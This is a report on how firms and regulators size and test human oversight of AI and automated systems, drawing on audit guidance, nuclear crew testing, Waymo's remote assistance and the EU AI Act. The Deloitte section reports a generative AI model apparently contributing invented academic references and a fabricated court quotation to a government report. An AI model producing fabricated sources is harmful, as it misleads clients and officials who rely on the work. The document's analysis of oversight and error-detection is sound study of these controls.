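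The *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined whether the country's six largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars) measure how their automated tools affect audit quality. It found "no formal monitoring" to quantify the effect, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). The firms mainly tracked how much staff used the tools, Scottish Financial News' *FRC* reports.

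Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, replied that assessing AI's effect on quality was "a subjective matter". She added that KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of its tools and was close to its target of having every auditor use AI on every audit. Whole audits are hard to judge objectively, since a poor one may do no visible harm for years. But a firm can run a largely objective test by counting how many of 100 planted misstatements its auditors find with and without a tool. Usage figures don't measure quality, since they could be just as high for a team that accepts everything the software suggests.

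In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on AI in audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator to cover generative and agentic tools. Agents were still at an early stage in British audits. PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* reports that Mark Babington, an FRC director, said AI adoption was accelerating and agentic AI was "expected to follow".

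The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) doesn't require a person to approve each step an agent takes. The person may set the goal and then review the agent's actions or outputs at specific control points. The position of those points affects which errors the reviewer can find. For example, an agent might read 400 sales contracts, extract the delivery terms, calculate how much revenue belongs to the year, and draft a conclusion. An auditor who reviews only the conclusion will see a plausible total, even if the agent has misread the delivery terms in one in ten contracts. At an earlier control point, the auditor could compare the extracted terms with 60 of the contracts. This would take ten hours at ten minutes per contract, and the sample would contain about six of the misread contracts.

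The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) describes four safeguards: the design of the system, its certification (the firm's formal approval of a tool before auditors use it), the training and governance of staff, and human review. Firms decide how much of each they need, so a firm could argue that a well-certified tool needs less human checking. To support that argument, it would have to know how the tool performs on real audits, but the six largest firms were not formally measuring this in 2025.

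ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* explains that the human auditor is always accountable. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) adds that reviewers must be competent to identify deficient output and alert to automation bias. But a competent partner can still have far too much output to read.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The best-known failure of review at a large accounting firm in this period involved consulting rather than auditing. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to examine the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also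 contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected report, published in October, disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model. Deloitte did not tell the Associated Press whether AI had produced the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

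Looking up all of the roughly 140 references in the original report would have taken less than five hours at two minutes each. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department stopped the report before publication. Rudge became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague on a subject he knew was outside the colleague's field. A reviewer without that knowledge could have found the error by searching for the title.

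Audit standards didn't apply to this report, so the case can't show how well auditors review AI-assisted work. An outsider would also find it much harder to discover a similar mistake in an audit. Rudge could look up the references because the report was public, but an auditor's working papers are confidential. If an AI system invented a delivery date or misread a contract, investors would see only a short report signed by the partner. Apart from the firm's own reviewers, a regulator's inspector might be the only person who ever compared the audit file with the original document.

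## How to set and test a staffing level

Most of the limits described so far came from expert opinion, payment rules or court rulings, and few from tests of reviewers at work. Other industries also let one person oversee several automated machines. The best-documented case is a nuclear power station, where the regulator accepted a small crew because operators had passed tests with a crew of that size.

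### Three operators for twelve reactors

The American company NuScale designed a power station in which up to 12 small reactors share one control room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, normally requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, so the station would have needed as many as 12. NuScale first proposed six operators. In August 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International, two crews each worked through three difficult scenarios in a simulator, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks of tests. NuScale later cut the crew to three operators, one for every four reactors, and ran new tests.

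The NRC's evaluation, published by NuScale (2021), describes the new scenarios. In one, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor's core, which put them under stress. Another combined a serious event on one reactor with trouble on a second. In the last, a single event affected every reactor, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. NuScale also made some of the automation fail. Only three of the 20 events in the scenarios had come up in the crews' training.

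The testers measured whether the crews finished each task in time, how heavy they found the workload, and how well they understood the state of the plant. The crews completed every task that had a time limit, but left one administrative task unfinished because something more urgent came up. Average workload scores ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100, depending on the operator's role, though one supervisor's score reached 80. Scores for understanding the plant averaged 97%. The NRC approved the three-person crew in May 2021.

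Two crews and three scenarios make only six trials. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The NRC could accept so few trials because these reactors require very little operator action. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers, notes that nobody has to intervene for 72 hours after any of the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. Only two human actions matter in rarer accidents, and one operator can do either from the control room. These features are conditions of the approval, so a plant that requires more operator action needs a new evaluation.

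The committee still warned that operators might become overconfident in the computer displays and recommended drills in which the displays partly fail. It also wanted an independent engineer to join the crew while the first plant started up. No such plant has tested the ratio in service. In 2025 Utility Dive reported that NuScale was still looking for its first American customer.

A professional firm can copy NuScale's testing method more easily than its staffing level. NuScale tested the hardest scenarios, set the pass marks in advance, and let the regulator watch. But the tests show only that three people can respond to problems that appear on their instruments. They provide little evidence about whether people would notice a wrong answer that looks plausible.

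### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, disclosed a much higher ratio in February 2026. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per assistant. That ratio is already out of date. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October.

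The assistants answer questions that a car's software sends when its confidence is low, and the software can reject their answers. They do not watch the cars continuously, steer or brake. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at two miles an hour, but had never done so outside training.

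The ratio of 43 cars per assistant doesn't measure how busy the assistants are. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). But Waymo's own figures imply that assistants can spend at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average, because 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time.

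A January 2026 incident in Austin shows how this arrangement can fail. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted an assistant to check whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were out, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The software had escalated the right case in time, but the human check introduced the error. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local one, but this assistant worked in Michigan.

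The other incident was a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that these requests arrived in a spike, which created a backlog and added to congestion. Seventy assistants could answer 30 requests at once, but 300 would leave most of the cars waiting. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so clearing a street might have required moving particular cars first. A law firm could face a similar spike if an appeal court changed the law on a clause that appears in all its contracts.

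Waymo's ratio is most relevant to professionals who handle escalations. But a Waymo assistant answers only the questions the car sends, while a lawyer or doctor who signs off on the work is also responsible for cases the system should have escalated but didn't.

### One pilot and many drones

Existing American rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The FAA has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, so there would be no single ratio. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the final version was still under federal review.

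The proposal would also change who is responsible. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says the people overseeing these flights would no longer need a pilot's certificate. Companies would instead train their own flight coordinators, who monitor flights, and appoint an operations supervisor. That supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's drones, according to Pilot Institute, a training company. DroneXL (2025) reports that the FAA expects most of these flights to be autonomous, with very little human involvement, and considers pilot certification a poor fit for them.

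In the FAA's drone proposal, an operations supervisor resembles a partner who signs for a whole department's work, but the FAA would put most of the responsibility on the company instead of a licensed individual. Safety requirements would be stricter for riskier flights. The proposal doesn't give professional firms a tested staffing ratio, but it suggests that they could vary supervision by risk, for example by treating a will differently from a parking appeal.

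### Working back from an acceptable error rate

To calculate its own ratio, a firm can first decide what share of released outputs it will accept being wrong. One defensible target is its error rate before automation, which it can estimate by having experts recheck a random sample of old files. It should set a much lower target for irreversible errors. A general target of 0.6%, for example, would allow six in every 1,000 contracts to name the wrong debtor, which few partners would accept.

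Suppose that the target is 0.6%, that the systems are wrong in 2% of outputs, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in what they read. If a reviewer chooses outputs at random, reads them before release and repairs every error found, then

released error rate = error rate × (1 − share checked × catch rate)

share checked = (1 − target ÷ error rate) ÷ catch rate = (1 − 0.6 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.8 = 87.5%

The reviewer in the running example has 360 minutes a day and takes five minutes per check. At 80% utilisation, which keeps the queue short, that allows 57.6 checks a day. Each system produces 40 outputs, of which the reviewer must read 35, so the reviewer can cover 57.6 ÷ 35 = 1.6 systems.

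Suppose a risk score flags a fifth of the outputs, and these contain 90% of the errors. The reviewer reads only the flagged outputs, eight a day from each system, and can cover 57.6 ÷ 8 = 7.2 systems. The released error rate is 2% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.56%, which meets the target.

Neither arrangement meets the target if the catch rate falls to 60%:

| What the reviewer reads | Catch rate | Systems covered | Released error rate |
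|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% of outputs, at random | 80% | 1.6 | 0.60% |
| The flagged fifth | 80% | 7.2 | 0.56% |
| 87.5% of outputs, at random | 60% | 1.6 | 0.95% |
| Every output | 60% | 1.4 | 0.80% |
| The flagged fifth | 60% | 7.2 | 0.92% |

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, too many still get through even when they read everything, so giving each reviewer fewer systems doesn't solve the problem. The firm needs a system that is wrong at most 1.5% of the time, better reviewers, or a second reader. If a second person independently reread 42% of the outputs and caught 60% of the errors the first had missed, the rate of released errors would return to 0.6%, but each reviewer could supervise only about one system.

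The flagged arrangement has almost no margin for error. It misses the target if the catch rate drops below 78%, or if the flags contain less than 87.5% of the errors. It also makes the person who signs responsible for four times as many mistakes. A reviewer with 7.2 systems releases 1.6 errors a day, compared with 0.4 for a reviewer who covers 1.6 systems with random checks. The firm as a whole is no worse off, because the four or five reviewers needed to cover the same 288 outputs with random checks would together release slightly more errors.

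The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce into correct outputs. If reviewers wrongly changed 0.5% of the correct outputs they read, the released error rate would rise from 0.60% to 1.03% with random checks and from 0.56% to 0.65% with flags.

### Measuring the inputs

To measure the error rate, experts should check a random sample of outputs more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer would. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that this costs more in law than in software because a qualified practitioner has to judge legal work, whereas programs can test software. Checking 1,000 outputs for 15 minutes each would take experts 250 hours.

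If 20 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the true error rate could still be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. At 1.2%, a reviewer making random checks could cover 2.3 systems, but at 3.1% the firm would just miss its target even if the reviewer read everything. A cautious firm would calculate its ratio from the upper end of the range and relax it as it gathers more evidence.

A firm should take checking time from records of ordinary work, and has to include the time spent opening files and repairing mistakes. A firm that uses flags needs a separate figure for flagged outputs, because they are probably harder to check. If each flagged output took eight minutes instead of five, the reviewer could cover 4.5 systems instead of 7.2.

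A firm has to plant errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate. The best ones copy mistakes the system has actually made, including omissions, and someone has to make sure none of them reaches a client. To be 95% confident that the true catch rate is at least 80%, the firm should require reviewers to find at least 87 of 100 planted errors. A team whose true rate is exactly 80% would usually fail that test, so the firm should base its ratio on a lower catch rate than it expects to measure.

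If one check in 20 is a planted error, a single reviewer will see 100 of them in about seven weeks, and a team of five will together see 100 in seven working days. When checks are random, planting at this rate raises the share of wrong outputs that reviewers see from 2% to about 7%. Reviewers who passed the test might do worse if errors became rare again, so the firm should keep planting them after the test ends.

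Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like* suggests that firms also record how often reviewers agree with the system. These records are easy to collect, but as in Utah's prescription pilot, they can't replace a measured catch rate.

### Testing at peak load

The firm should test its reviewers on the busiest day it expects, since an average day will not show whether they skim when work piles up. Suppose volume rises by half at the end of a quarter. A reviewer with 7.2 systems then has 86 flagged outputs to read, which would take 432 minutes when only 360 are available. The reviewer can either hold some back until the next day or spend about four minutes on each. The firm should decide beforehand which it wants, and plant enough errors during the peak to find out what reviewers actually do.

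A firm could apply the nuclear advisers' idea of a partial failure by making its risk score stop flagging one type of document, without warning anyone, and seeing how long the team takes to notice. It could also simulate a faulty software update that puts the same mistake into every system's work at once, much as the blackout affected all of Waymo's cars in the same part of the city.

A firm that passes can raise the ratio in stages. In this example, one check in 20 is always a planted error, and the last stage reserves another one in ten for unflagged outputs:

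| Stage | What the reviewer reads | Systems covered | Expected released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every output | 1.4 | 0.40% |
| 2 | The flagged fifth and a quarter of the rest | 3.4 | 0.52% |
| 3 | The flagged fifth and about 3% of the rest | 6.1 | 0.56% |

During stage 1, the firm can run the risk score without showing it to reviewers, and count how many of the errors they find would have been flagged. A team of ten reviewers would find about 100 errors in 12 working days. If the score flagged 90 of them, the firm could be 95% confident that it flags at least 83% of such errors, which is just enough for stage 2. Stage 3 requires about 87%, so the firm would have to find several hundred errors before starting it. The estimate may also be too high, because the score may miss the same errors that reviewers overlook.

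Utah's phased pilot set out in advance when doctors would review less. A firm also needs to decide in advance what will make it review more, because once clients rely on the higher output, a manager will find it hard to reduce. For the team of ten, the rules might be:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the software, or the firm starts a new type of work | Return to stage 1 for the affected work |
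| Reviewers find fewer than 75 of the last 100 planted errors | Go back one stage and retest |
| Random checks find six or more unflagged errors in a month, when about two are expected | Return to stage 1 and rebuild the risk score |
| Checking takes up more than 80% of reviewers' time for a week, or they become much faster without explanation | Switch off a system, or add a reviewer |
| A serious error reaches a client | Hold similar outputs until someone has found the cause |

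If the true catch rate were still 80%, reviewers would find fewer than 75 planted errors by chance in about one of every 11 tests. Such a false alarm reduces the firm's capacity for a few weeks, while keeping a higher ratio after a real decline would let more errors through every day. Reviewers also need the authority to hold back outputs, since they are likely to notice an overload before it shows up in a monthly report.

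### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk, but sets no ratio. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. The final text closely follows the draft that Pinsent Masons describes, except that overseers now need to understand the system "properly" rather than "fully".

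Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the supplier's instructions, to monitor the system's performance, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An insurer that gave a doctor one second per decision would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. But a regulator would have to make that argument case by case, because the Act doesn't define how much time is enough.

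Many professional uses are outside these duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that a system is high-risk if it belongs to one of eight listed areas, or if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of such a product. The listed areas cover software that helps a judge research and apply the law, ranks emergency patients by urgency, or assesses a person's creditworthiness, among other uses. They generally don't cover a law firm's drafting tool or software that reconciles accounts or tests a company's ledgers. Software that reads scans can count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

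The duties for the listed areas were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the oversight duties suit AI agents, which companies buy because they can work with little supervision. A stop button is of limited use when the supervisor sees only the final result of many steps.

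### Fixed ratios or performance tests

A legislature could instead set a fixed limit, as American law does with its daily cap on cervical smears. Such a limit is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to count, and it protects reviewers from an employer who wants them to go faster. It also works in a small practice that lacks the resources to plant hundreds of errors.

A limit on the number of systems would be easy to get around, however. A firm limited to five systems per lawyer could merge ten agents into five, and the lawyer would have just as much to read. A cap on outputs checked per hour would be harder to avoid, but it would have to differ between a parking appeal and a merger agreement, and legislators would have to revise it as systems changed.

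A fixed staffing number can become outdated. The nuclear rule that would have required 12 operators at NuScale's plant dates from 1983, when the NRC published it for plants with one or two reactors to a control room. In March 2026, the NRC finalised an alternative set of rules for new reactors, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Under these rules, a company whose plant relies on its operators for safety proposes its own staffing numbers and supports them with studies of how people perform the work, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026). The NRC must then approve the plan.

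That approach depends on a regulator expert enough to challenge the company's evidence. The NRC's staff watched recordings of NuScale's trials, examined changes to the simulator and sent the company 15 written questions about a single design. A state bar or medical board could not do this for thousands of firms whose software changes every few weeks. If firms tested themselves without an outside examiner, they could plant errors that are easy to find.

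A combination would probably work better than either method alone. A profession could set a default limit on how fast anyone may review each broad type of work, and let a firm exceed that limit only after it passes a test in which an outside body has planted errors. Small practices could stay within the default. The professional body would only have to examine firms that wanted to exceed it, and those firms could pay for the test. The plan's weakness is the default, because any number chosen today would rest on little evidence, and employers readily treat a maximum as a target, as they did with the smear cap.

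### Liability and insurance

Where no law sets a ratio, the cost of being sued is the main limit on how many systems a firm gives each reviewer. *Mind the Gap* (McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues, 2026) argues that the outcome of a claim will depend on whether the person who approved the output had a realistic chance to find the error.

A reviewer who supervises 1.6 systems and has five minutes per check can answer that question more easily than one who supervises 7.2 and whose firm released four outputs in five unread. The second reviewer's firm would have to defend how it chose which outputs to read. Records of planted errors, random checks and peak-load tests would help it show that the choice was reasonable. The same records could also help the client's lawyers, because they would show that the firm expected about one output in 180 to be wrong. But a firm that measured nothing to avoid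 that risk would have little evidence that its review was real.

Professional indemnity policies often cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened, so it matters when an error is discovered. McNerlin and colleagues give the example of a will drafted in 2026 whose error is discovered many years later. If insurers have excluded AI-related claims by then, the firm may have no cover for work that was insured when it was done. McNerlin and colleagues also report that these exclusions are broader in the United States than most policyholders expect, but not yet standard in Britain.

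A firm should be slower to raise the ratio for wills and leases than for monthly accounts, even if the measured error rates are the same. A mistake in the accounts may surface at the next reconciliation, while a system that drafts 40 wills a day could repeat a faulty clause for years before anyone relies on it. In a year of 240 working days, it would produce 9,600 wills with the same defect, and the firm would have to rely on whatever insurance it still had when the claims arrived.
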